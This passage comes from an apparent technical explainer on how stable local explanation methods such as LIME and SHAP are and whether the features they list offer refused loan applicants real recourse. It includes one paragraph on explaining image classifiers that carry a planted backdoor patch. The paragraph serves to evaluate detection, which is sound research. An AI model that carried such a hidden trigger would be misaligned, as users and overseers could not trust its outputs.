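- The variables stability index (VSI) takes every pair of runs, divides the number of features that both selected by K, and averages the results.
- The coefficients stability index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around a feature's weight in each run that selected it. It finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, then averages these shares over the features.

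Suppose three runs with K = 3 give these intervals:

| Run | Income | Utilisation | Age | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | −0.24 to −0.20 | 0.01 to 0.03 | not selected |
| 2 | 0.09 to 0.13 | −0.21 to −0.17 | not selected | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.07 to 0.11 | −0.18 to −0.14 | 0.02 to 0.04 | not selected |

Runs 1 and 3 share all three features, and the other two pairs of runs share two, so the VSI is the average of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, or 78. For the CSI, every pair of intervals overlaps for income and for age. For utilisation, the intervals from runs 1 and 3 don't overlap, so only two of its three pairs do. Debts is left out because it has only one interval. The CSI is therefore the average of 1, 2/3 and 1, or 89.

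The CSI can be close to 100 even when the weights vary a lot between runs, so the standard deviation in step 3 is worth reporting as well. If the intervals are accurate, two of them will fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, however few samples each run used, because fewer samples also make the intervals wider. A low CSI means that the weights vary even more than the regression's own error estimates predict.

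The test is quick for a small table. Visani and colleagues applied it to a credit risk model with 20 features, trained on data from Italian lenders. Ten runs took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. With a badly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, the runs gave very different explanations for the same borrower.

### Ways to reduce the variation

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. The spread of a weight falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the spread takes four times as many. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a number of samples that is always enough for the weights to settle. Both this number and a similar bound by Tan and colleagues contain the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. The factor is about 9 million at a width of 0.5 and 6 × 10²⁷ at 0.25. These are worst-case bounds, so far fewer samples may be enough, but they suggest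 that narrow kernels need many more samples than wide ones.

Each sample requires a query to f, which can be slow. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, found that LIME's running time on an image classifier rose in proportion to the number of samples. In 20 seconds, LIME could use only about 100 samples, and three runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations.

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, works out how many samples to draw. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME takes the two candidates that correlate best with what the surrogate has not yet explained. It tests whether their order would probably hold in a fresh set of samples. If the test is inconclusive, it restarts with a larger number:

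n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)²

Here n is the current number of samples, z_α is the value the test requires and z_p is the value obtained from the current samples. If 1,000 samples give a z_p of 0.8 and z_α is 1.645, S-LIME needs about 4,200 samples.

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times on each of 50 records and compared the resulting feature lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For the top five features, the average index on the breast-cancer data was 0.80 with LIME and 0.84 with S-LIME. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, it was 0.34 with LIME and 0.99 with S-LIME. But LIME had only 1,000 samples per run, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the first dataset and 100,000 on the second, so much of the gain may come from the extra samples. With S-LIME's test, the analyst doesn't have to guess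 how many samples to draw. If two features matter equally, no number of samples will settle their order, and S-LIME stops at its sample limit.

Two methods with similar names use Bayesian regression for different purposes. BayLIME, from Zhao and colleagues, combines each fitted weight with an estimate made beforehand, called a prior. For a single feature, the result is approximately

weight = (n₀ × prior weight + n × fitted weight) / (n₀ + n)

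where n is the effective number of new samples and n₀ is the number that the prior counts as. Suppose the prior weight is 0.10 and counts as 200 samples, and two runs with n = 100 give fitted weights of −0.05 and 0.25. The combined weights are 0.05 and 0.15, so the gap between the runs shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10.

BayLIME's prior has to come from another source, such as explanations of similar inputs or another explanation method. BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME without an informative prior, and Zhao and colleagues concede that with a wrong prior it may be "consistently and robustly bad".

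A weak prior can still help a little. The BayLIME paper tested this on two image classifiers with a hidden flaw that made them mislabel any picture containing a small planted patch. A detection tool supplied the prior, and each method was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely the area it highlighted matched the patch. The tool alone scored 0 and 0.150 on the two classifiers, LIME scored 0.385 and 0.599, and BayLIME scored 0.406 and 0.637.

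BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, keeps LIME's weights and adds a credible interval, a range that should contain the weight with a stated probability. It also uses a small first batch to estimate the total number of samples needed for a 95% interval that extends W on either side of the weight:

N = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²)

where s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error and π̄ is the average weight of a sample. If s² is 0.05 and π̄ is 0.5, a W of 0.05 takes about 615 samples and a W of 0.025 about 2,460. The number varies between inputs even for the same model. For pictures of the digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting that Slack and colleagues tried.

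The 95% intervals computed from 100 samples contained the weights computed from 10,000 samples in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the intervals indicate where LIME's weights will settle. But if a linear surrogate fits f badly, the intervals still narrow around its weights as the number of samples increases.

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the random sampling. It groups the training records into clusters, finds the cluster of the record closest to x, and fits a linear model to the records in that cluster. Over ten runs on one patient from each of three medical datasets, the lists of features never changed. With LIME, the average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between the lists was between 9% and 58%.

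DLIME scored perfectly because it has no random step and so always gives the same answer. Zafar and Khan did not compare how well the two surrogates matched the model. Each of the three datasets produced only two clusters, so the neighbourhoods were large, but the hepatitis data had just 64 training records to divide between the two. Visani and colleagues point out that the approximation may be poor where there are few records. DLIME also requires the training data, which an outsider seldom has.

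### Stable explanations that are wrong

A heavy penalty on the size of the weights can make a surrogate more stable but less accurate. For a single feature measured from its average, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary weight by A/(A + λ), where λ is the penalty and A is the weighted sum of the feature's squared values. If A is 50 and λ is 4,950, the multiplier is 0.01. Weights that varied between 0.05 and 0.15 from run to run now vary between 0.0005 and 0.0015. They all round to 0.00, so the surrogate is almost perfectly stable, but it predicts nearly the same score for everyone.

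This can happen by accident with a narrow kernel. A penalty of 1 is small when A is 50, but if most samples have weights close to zero, A may be 0.01, which makes the multiplier about 0.01 too. The runs still differ by as much in relative terms, and dividing the spread by the average weight, as the formula from Nanduri and colleagues does, would show this.

*OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up by three of the researchers who proposed the stability indices, looks for the most stable explanation that still fits f well locally, as measured by R². This guards against the ridge problem, but the neighbourhood can still be wrong for the question. The surrogate fitted to the narrow region around the invented lender's applicant has a perfect R² and would be the same on every run, but earning more still wouldn't get the applicant the loan.

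### Small changes to the input

To test robustness, the analyst compares explanations of nearby inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, define a local Lipschitz measure:

L(x) = max over x̃ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

where e(x) is the list of weights at x. L(x) is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. A search algorithm looks for the worst x̃ with a fixed budget, which was only 40 explanations for LIME and SHAP, so the true maximum may be higher. When the features are categories, they compare x only with real records that lie within ε. They set no threshold for a good value and use the measure to compare methods.

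For LIME's default bins, L(x) has no upper limit near the edge of a bin, where the coefficients jump.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier, but differed considerably between some neighbouring inputs for a neural network. When they added slight noise to pictures of handwritten digits, the predicted probabilities barely changed, but the explanations changed a lot, LIME's most of all. Gradient methods were usually more stable, but in one case a network labelled two almost identical photographs as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, and the gradient maps looked very different.

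For LIME, the measure also includes variation between runs. If the explanations from two runs on the same input differ by 0.02, comparing inputs that are 0.001 apart can give a value of 20 even when the underlying explanation has not changed. An analyst should therefore measure the variation between runs first, and average several runs at each input. The same problem affects a result from Slack and colleagues, who used this measure to report that their Bayesian methods were 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP. They also changed how the samples were drawn, so some of the improvement may reflect less noisy weights.

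Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of explanations from C-LIME, which fits slopes to samples from a normal distribution centred on x. If the slope of f never exceeds M and the samples have a standard deviation of σ, the constant is at most M/(2σ), regardless of the number of features. Halving σ doubles this limit, so a narrower neighbourhood gives a weaker guarantee.

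Making an explanation more robust than the model is not always desirable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including noise in an image's background, whereas someone studying the phenomenon being modeled needs the influences that persist from one input to the next. Fokkema and colleagues prove that robustness can conflict with recourse for applicants.

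*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) proposes LINEX, which keeps the features whose effect is similar across several versions of the neighbourhood. The simplest way to make these versions is to resample one set of perturbed inputs. LINEX treats each version as a player in a game. Each player chooses a weight between −γ and γ for every feature, and the surrogate's weight for a feature is the sum of the players' weights. The players take turns adjusting their weights so that the sum best fits their own samples, until none can improve the fit.

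Suppose there are two players and γ is 1. If a total weight of 0.3 on a feature best fits one player's samples and −0.2 best fits the other's, the first player raises its own weight to 1 and the second lowers its own to −1. The total is zero, so the feature drops out, whereas an ordinary regression on all the samples would give it a weight of about 0.05. If the best totals are instead 0.3 and 0.1, the first player again goes up to 1, but the second stops at −0.9, because the total is then 0.1. LINEX therefore removes a feature when the players' best weights have opposite signs, and otherwise uses the one closer to zero.

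Dhurandhar and colleagues also measure how consistent the sign of each feature's weight is across several explanations. If the weight is positive in eight of ten explanations and negative in two, the feature scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. They argue that consistent signs matter for recourse, because it makes little sense to tell one person to raise their salary and someone almost identical to lower it. On a dataset of iris flowers, LINEX's weights differed much less between neighbours than LIME's, and its fidelity was similar.

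Dropping a feature whose sign varies between explanations protects an applicant from advice that would backfire a short distance away, but it could mislead a developer, who would want to know that f uses the feature. A consistent sign also doesn't guarantee that following the advice will change the decision. For example, income has a slope of 0.1 in every version of the invented applicant's narrow neighbourhood, but raising it may not be enough.

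### Different settings and different methods

The analyst can test the settings the same way, by changing one at a time. Zhao and colleagues draw 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and take the median change in the weights per unit change in width. They use enough samples to keep the variation between runs small, so that it can be separated from the effect of the width. Informative priors made the explanations less sensitive to the width, since a prior does not depend on it.

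Explanation methods also disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all compared the top features, their order and their signs, and thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the weights.

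Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method lists utilisation (−), income (+) and age (+), in that order, and another lists utilisation (−), age (+) and income (−).

| Measure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top K features that are on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 0.33 |
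| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, using enough samples that variation between runs should explain little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple inputs. Feature agreement was higher, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs,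 with a rank correlation of 0.90, perhaps because both used the same image patches.

Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline.

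The invented lender shows how this can produce opposite signs. The slope for income is +0.1, but Kernel SHAP, with an approved applicant as the baseline, gives income −0.1 because the applicant being explained earns less than the baseline. Sign agreement would count this as a conflict, although both numbers imply that a higher income would raise the score. The difference over utilisation is more serious because utilisation decides the application. Its slope is zero and its SHAP value is −0.3, so only Kernel SHAP identifies it.

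In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants favoured some methods over others, choosing Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

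*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them more often. This training changes f, so it can't show which explanation of an existing model to trust, and methods that agree may still be wrong in the same way. To resolve a disagreement, an analyst has to decide whether the question is about a slope, a contribution or a particular change, and then query f to check the answer.

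## Checking whether the listed features can change the outcome

A surrogate can match f closely, give the same weights on every run, and still list features that are no use to a refused applicant. Its top features only amount to advice if four things hold:

- The person can change the feature.
- The person knows whether to raise it or lower it.
- A change within their reach is large enough to take the score over the threshold.
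- The surrogate is still accurate at the changed point.

Neither LIME nor SHAP tests whether changing the features it lists would change the outcome. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a hypothetical credit refusal in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. From the weights alone, the applicant can't tell whether changing one of these features would be enough to get approved, whether both would have to change, or whether changing both would still fail.

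### Solving for the change

If the surrogate is linear in the features' numerical values, anyone can solve it for the change in one feature that would reach the threshold:

change in feature j = (threshold − g(x)) / w_j

For the invented lender, the surrogate fitted close to the applicant is g = 0.1 × income, with an R² of 1 and zero weight on utilisation. At x, g is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, so by this formula income has to rise by 0.2/0.1 = 2, from 3 to 5. But at an income of 5 the applicant's actual score is 0.4, and the lender refuses again, as it would at any income. Lowering utilisation to 0.5 gives a score of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and approval, even though the same calculation divides by zero for utilisation, which suggests that changing it cannot help.

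A single query to f at an income of 5 would have shown that the advice was bad, so whoever gives the advice should first test every proposed change on f. That query would not have found the good advice, which was to change utilisation, because utilisation has zero weight in this surrogate. Finding it requires also querying f with changes to the zero-weight features.

The surrogate fitted to the whole range of incomes and utilisations, g = 0.475 + 0.05 × income − 0.45 × utilisation, has an R² of 0.77 but is more useful here than the one with a perfect R², which gives no proposal that works. It gives the applicant a score of 0.22, so to reach 0.5, utilisation would have to fall by 0.28/0.45 = 0.62, to 0.28. The lender approves the applicant at that level, although the applicant would have paid off more debt than necessary. The surrogate's target for income is 8.6, which the lender refuses.

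The formula does not apply to LIME's default output for tables, because those weights refer to ranges and not to amounts.

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) makes the check on f quantitative with a method called CLEAR. CLEAR finds the true change needed by moving one feature away from x in regular steps, with the others held fixed, until f's decision flips. It then fits a regression that has to pass through x, using about 200 samples spread between x and the decision boundary, and solves it for the same change. In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. According to the regression, the patient's glucose would have to fall by 0.512 standardised units to bring the probability down to 0.5, while the true figure was 0.557.

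They solved LIME's surrogates in the same way, with the ranges switched off. Across five datasets, only 12% to 30% of LIME's answers were within 0.25 of the true change, compared with 39% to 80% of CLEAR's. The 12% came from data on credit-card defaults, where LIME's R² averaged about 0.7 and its surrogates classified over 94% of the test cases correctly. CLEAR had a milder form of the same problem. In one experiment on census data, its R² was 0.97, but only 59% of its answers were within 0.25.

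White and d'Avila Garcez concede that LIME's inventors had a different purpose. Their best figures for CLEAR, 55% to 99.8%, are also flattering, because in those runs they added the true answers to the data used to fit the regression. An applicant who only wants to know what to change doesn't need the regression, since CLEAR's first step already finds the answer by querying f, though it ignores whether the applicant could make the change.

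### Weights on the score and effects on the decision

LIME and SHAP usually explain the score, while the applicant cares about the decision. One of the examples from Fernández-Loría and colleagues shows how far apart these can be. In lending terms, suppose an application has three warning flags, A, B and C, and the lender refuses anyone with a risk score of at least 1. Each flag counts as 1 if present, and the risk score is

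A + B + 10AC + 10BC

With all three flags, the score is 22. The Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so C ranks first. But clearing C leaves a score of 2, and the lender still refuses. C adds to the score only when A or B is present, and either A or B alone is enough for a refusal, so the applicant has to clear both A and B.

An analyst can compute Shapley values for the decision instead of the score. C then drops to 0, while A and B get 0.5 each. However, the values would be the same if the lender refused only people who have both A and B, even though the applicant would then need to clear only one of the two instead of both.

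### Responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues replace the weight with a direct count of the changes that work. The responsiveness score of feature j for a refused person x is

μ_j(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a is in A_j(x) )

where A_j(x) is the set of feasible actions on feature j, all equally likely. An action is a change to that one feature, together with any changes to other features that follow from it. A score of 0 means that no feasible change to this feature would reverse the refusal, and a score of 1 means that every one would. The explanation lists the features with the highest scores and leaves out those that score 0.

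Someone has to state what is feasible. People who know the features can write the constraints in ordinary language, and the analyst translates them into equations:

| Kind of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| No change possible | Nobody can choose a different age |
| One direction only | A record of a recent payment can appear but not disappear |
| Whole numbers within limits | Late payments run from 0 to 12 |
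| Valid categories | A person owns, rents or has some other housing, and only one of these |
| Logical link | A savings balance requires a savings account |
| Causal link | Two more years of account history make the person two years older |

The reachable set of feature j consists of the points a person can reach through actions on j, and the feature's score is the share of those points that f approves. In an example from Cheon and colleagues, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant could reduce the loans to two, one or none. The model approves at two and none but refuses at one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0.

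One of the two ways to build a reachable set is to enumerate it, which is possible when the feature and everything it affects take discrete values. For each possible change to the feature, an optimisation program finds the smallest action that satisfies the constraints, stores it, rules it out and searches again until no actions are left. This gives an exact score.

For continuous features, the computer instead draws random changes within the feature's limits and keeps those that satisfy the constraints linking several features, until it has enough points. Cheon and colleagues drew 500 for each feature. If 1% of the feasible changes worked, 500 draws would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Reachable sets don't depend on f, so a lender can build them once and use them to test any number of models.

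In the loan example, suppose utilisation could change to any of the ten other values among 0, 0.1, …, 1.0. The lender approves at six of these ten values, from 0 to 0.5, so utilisation scores 0.6. Income scores 0 whatever incomes are feasible. The explanation therefore lists only utilisation, whereas the surrogate fitted close to the applicant listed only income.

The 0.6 is not the applicant's chance of getting the loan, because applicants don't choose a new utilisation at random. Someone who knows that the limit is 0.5 can aim for it, and nobody who wants a loan would raise utilisation to 1.0. Cheon and colleagues defend the random choice by arguing that a list of features doesn't specify how much to change them, so the reader has the best chance with the feature for which the largest share of changes work. If the notice also gives the amount, how hard the change is to make matters more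 than the score.

### The lending study

Cheon and colleagues then tested the lists of up to four features that LIME and SHAP would give to refused applicants. They used three public datasets: 5,842 home-equity records from the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records, and 120,268 records from the Give Me Some Credit competition. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees.

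The table shows the percentage of refused applicants whose list contained no feature that could reverse the refusal on its own. "Best possible" is the percentage of refused applicants who have no such feature to list, so no method could reach a lower figure. "Filtered" lists leave out features that nobody can change.

| Dataset and model | Best possible | LIME | LIME, filtered | SHAP | SHAP, filtered |
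|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 59.0 | 92.7 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| FICO, random forest | 68.3 | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| FICO, XGBoost | 74.7 | 93.2 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| German, logistic regression | 25.8 | 91.7 | 59.4 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| German, random forest | 52.0 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 89.1 | 64.6 |
| German, XGBoost | 31.8 | 100.0 | 70.5 | 99.1 | 67.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 27.6 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 33.1 |
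| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 6.8 | 56.5 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 21.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 24.0 | 41.8 | 31.6 | 43.3 | 30.6 |

With logistic regression on the FICO data, 22.2% of the refused applicants had no recourse, and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together. The remaining 41.0% had at least one feature that could reverse the refusal if changed alone. LIME's list included such a feature for about 18% of that 41.0%, and SHAP's list did for about 55%.

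Filtering out features that a person cannot change, such as age, helped in every case, but only partly. The filtered SHAP lists came closest to the best possible result for XGBoost on the FICO data, where they were within five percentage points of it, but the unfiltered lists were already within eight. On the German data, well over half of the filtered lists still had no feature that could change the outcome on its own. Filtering still leaves in features that the person can change, but not by enough to reach the threshold.

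The test somewhat disadvantages LIME and SHAP, because it counts a list as a failure even if changing two of its features together would have worked. Lists built from responsiveness scores contain only responsive features by construction, so this is not evidence for the method. Their coverage is more informative. In the FICO test, only 41.0% of refused applicants received such a list, with an average of 2.3 features each. The rest could not have changed the outcome by changing any single feature.

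Other researchers have found a similar mismatch using a different method. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) define a measure close to the responsiveness score, the share of changes to a feature that alter the outcome, but without limits on what a person can do. They also searched for inputs that would reverse a prediction. On census-income and German credit data, they found more reversals by changing only the features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three. This comparison favours the larger group of features, which gives the search more freedom. A result from a hospital-admissions model is stronger evidence because it compares single features. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed more predictions than changing its first. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning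 interpretability* (2026) reports some mismatches of this kind in data for assessing oil and gas prospects.

This does not mean that LIME and SHAP fail at their own task, because importance methods "were not designed to explain system decisions", as Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models no attribution method can both be continuous and always provide recourse, so better tuning would not entirely remove the problem.

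### Which direction, and how far

A responsive feature can still mislead someone who doesn't know which way to change it or by how much. Cheon and colleagues studied this using an XGBoost model and 23,459 refused applicants from a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept the features continuous.

Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP lists and was responsive in 20.6% of these cases. Cheon and colleagues report that approval required a lower income in 10.7% of cases, but almost anyone who saw "income" on a refusal notice would try to earn more. If nothing else changed, one applicant earning 4,100 a month would have to earn at least 581 less to get the loan.

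Credit utilisation could be just as awkward. The model would have approved one applicant, whose utilisation was 0.99, at a value below 0.504 or between 0.651 and 0.677, but at no other value up to 0.99. Reducing utilisation to 0.66 would therefore have led to approval, but reducing it further to 0.55 would have led to another refusal.

Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained at least one feature that was responsive, changed the outcome at every value past some threshold, and had to move in the direction most people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such features.

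Overfitting may partly explain these oddities. The model's AUC was 0.937 on its training records and 0.830 on new ones, so the narrow band around 0.66 could reflect a handful of past borrowers. The lender would still use this model to score the applicant. A lender can avoid the problem by using a model whose score only rises or only falls as each feature increases, such as a logistic regression on the numerical values. Otherwise, it can use the reachable set to state which ranges work.

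### Fixed predictions

If every feature scores 0, either the person has to change several features at once or no feasible change will help. In the second case, any list of reasons gives false hope to someone looking for a way to get approved.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) shows how an accurate model can leave people with no way to change a refusal. In its example, a model predicts loan repayment from two yes/no features, whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model predicts that only people with two yeses will fail to repay. The data include 42 such people, 15 of whom repaid, and none can ever leave that group. A lender using the model would never lend to such people, so it would not collect the repayment records that could correct the model.

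To prove that a prediction is fixed, an auditor has to build the reachable set for all the features together and check that the model refuses every point in it. An unsuccessful search isn't proof, because it can miss a route to approval. On the FICO data, the popular search tool DiCE found no route for 42.7% of the people an XGBoost model refused, but nearly half of them had one.

Kothari and colleagues suggest using such audits to choose between models of similar accuracy. On the FICO data, 31.3% of the people refused by their random forest had fixed predictions, against 22.3% for XGBoost, so they recommend XGBoost. Cheon and colleagues later found the same 31.3% for the random forest on this dataset, but 53.1% for a newly trained XGBoost model with about the same accuracy as the earlier one. A lender therefore needs to audit the particular model it will use, and cannot rely on results from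 another model of the same type.

Auditing the people in a dataset can also miss future applicants who have no recourse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) divides the FICO applicants into 155 groups by characteristics that nobody can change. Checking only the training records suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups. The true figure, covering every possible member of each group, was 54.2%. The paper's method searches whole regions instead of testing one person at a time, but it works only for linear models with known weights.

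One such model is Pennsylvania's risk score for criminal sentencing, which adds up points for 37 features. Lawless and colleagues found two groups, defined by age and sex, whose members could never count as low-risk, even if they could change their entire criminal history. They needed no defendant records to show this.

### How the answer depends on the constraints

The result can depend on which changes are treated as feasible. In the loan example, utilisation scored 0.6 when any of ten values was possible. If it can only fall, nine values remain and six of them work, so the score is 0.67. If the applicant can reduce it by at most 0.4, only one of four values works and the score is 0.25. If they can reduce it by at most 0.3, the score is 0 and the prediction is fixed.

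Kothari and colleagues found an equally large effect in the FICO data. About 99% of the people refused by the logistic regression appeared to have recourse when a method enforced only simple constraints, such as whole-number values and permitted directions of change. Also enforcing the links between features cut this to 77.8%.

Cheon and colleagues used only constraints that nobody would dispute, but real applicants face others, such as rent or poor health. Tighter constraints can raise the score, so it isn't strictly the upper bound on the true score that they describe. In the loan example, ruling out an increase in utilisation raised it from 0.6 to 0.67. But if no change works under loose constraints, none will work under tighter ones. A score of zero is therefore reliable, provided that the constraints don't exclude anything the person could really do, while a positive score only means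 that the feature might help.

In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) extend the scores to changes in several features at once and to side effects that are partly random. They recommend repeating the test under every plausible set of constraints to see whether the conclusion holds. They also remove constraints one at a time to find out which one keeps a prediction fixed.

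This test was applied to a model trained on data from 29,400 New York defendants to predict rearrest. Of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% would have kept that prediction even if they could have cleared their criminal history. Most of these predictions could change once the test allowed changes to age at release or the answer on drug abuse, so they depended on those features rather than on past offences.

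Sampling reduces the computation such audits need. On the German credit data, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions with 30 random points per person, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. But they counted a prediction as unresponsive if fewer than 10% of the feasible changes would change the outcome, or fewer than 1% in the rearrest study. A person who could get approved through one rare change would therefore count as having no way to do so, even though that change would be enough if they knew about it.

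## What a single attribution vector cannot guarantee

An attribution gives each person a single vector with one number per feature. Two theorems limit what such a vector can do, however well the analyst chooses the samples and the neighbourhood. The first, from Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, covers every attribution method. The second covers a narrower class that includes SHAP, but its conclusion is stronger.

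### Pointing towards recourse

Fokkema and colleagues read the vector as a direction in which to move. They assume that a person at x can move at most a distance δ, subject to constraints such as features that never change. The person has a goal, for example a score above the threshold, or a rise in the score of at least τ. T(x) is the set of inputs that are within reach and meet the goal. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

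φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

Following the vector φ must therefore lead to at least one input that provides recourse. The vector's length doesn't matter, and any direction that leads to such an input is acceptable. If a person has no recourse, φ can be anything.

This is a lenient test. The invented lender's applicant has an income of 3 and a utilisation of 0.9, with SHAP values of −0.1 and −0.3 against an approved baseline. Treated as a direction, these values mean lowering both features. When utilisation has fallen to 0.5, income has fallen by only 0.13, and the score is 0.287 + 0.3 = 0.587, which is enough for approval. SHAP therefore passes despite its odd advice to lower income. The local slope, 0.1 for income and zero for utilisation, fails because it changes only income, and no level of income gets this applicant the loan while utilisation stays at 0.9.

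### Why a continuous attribution has to fail somewhere

For some models, no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous in x. The simplest case has one feature and f(x) = x². A person wants to raise f by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

Moving right by a distance a changes f by a(2x + a). If any move to the right helps, the longest one, a = 2, helps most and raises f by 4x + 4. This gain is at least 1 when x is −0.75 or more. By symmetry, moving left by 2 raises f by at least 1 when x is 0.75 or less.

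| Position | Moves that work | Sign that φ needs |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Left only | Negative |
| −0.75 to 0.75 | Left or right | Either, but not zero |
| Above 0.75 | Right only | Positive |

A continuous φ that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between. The person at that point could succeed by moving either way, but gets no advice. φ can avoid zero only by jumping, for instance from −1 to +1 at x = 0, and then people at −0.01 and 0.01 get opposite advice.

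The conflict disappears if people can't move as far. With a limit of 0.9, moving right gives recourse only to people at about 0.11 or above, and moving left only to people at about −0.11 or below. Nobody in between has recourse, so φ can pass through zero there.

A continuous attribution may fail at only a single point, but the advice people take from it can still change abruptly there. SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of x, gives 2x here and fails only at exactly zero. People act on the sign of this value, which flips at zero, so a small change in x near zero can reverse the advice.

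Other continuous methods fail for many more people. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of the hill-shaped curve f(x) = e^(−x²), where the goal is to lower f by some factor. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at the peak. Someone far to the right of the peak would be told to move left, over the hill, even though moving right is the only change within their reach that can help.

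### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem holds for any δ above zero and any goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the move, under two further conditions. Some change in output must be able to satisfy a person who is not already satisfied, and the inputs must include a line segment longer than δ along which people can move freely in both directions. Fokkema and colleagues then construct a continuous f that is low along a stretch of length 1.5δ and high beyond both ends. People near each end can reach the high values only on their own side, while people in the middle can reach those on both sides, as with x².

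A feature that can only increase does not by itself meet the second condition, because the advice to increase it is the same for everyone and works for everyone who has recourse.

When people can change only one feature, a suitable attribution exists if and only if everyone who has recourse can be divided into a group told to increase the feature and a group told to decrease it, where each person can succeed by following that advice and neither group touches the edge of the other. A similar condition applies when there are several features but each person can change only one.

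This second version matters for short explanations. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 5 or a utilisation of at most 0.3, and applicants can raise income by up to 1 or cut utilisation by up to 0.2, but not both. An applicant with an income of 4.5 and a utilisation of 0.9 can get approved only by raising income, while one with 1 and 0.4 can get approved only by cutting utilisation. Applicants with 4.5 and 0.4 can do either, and they connect the two groups. Somewhere between the groups, a continuous attribution must be zero or indicate both changes at once. If applicants could make both changes, the advice could shift gradually from one feature to the other.

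### Convex sets and circles

Fokkema and colleagues also prove that an attribution can be both continuous and recourse sensitive if people can move in any direction and the approved inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the set also includes its boundary, each refused person has exactly one nearest approved point, and two people's nearest points are never farther apart than the people themselves. The vector from x to the nearest approved point therefore has both properties.

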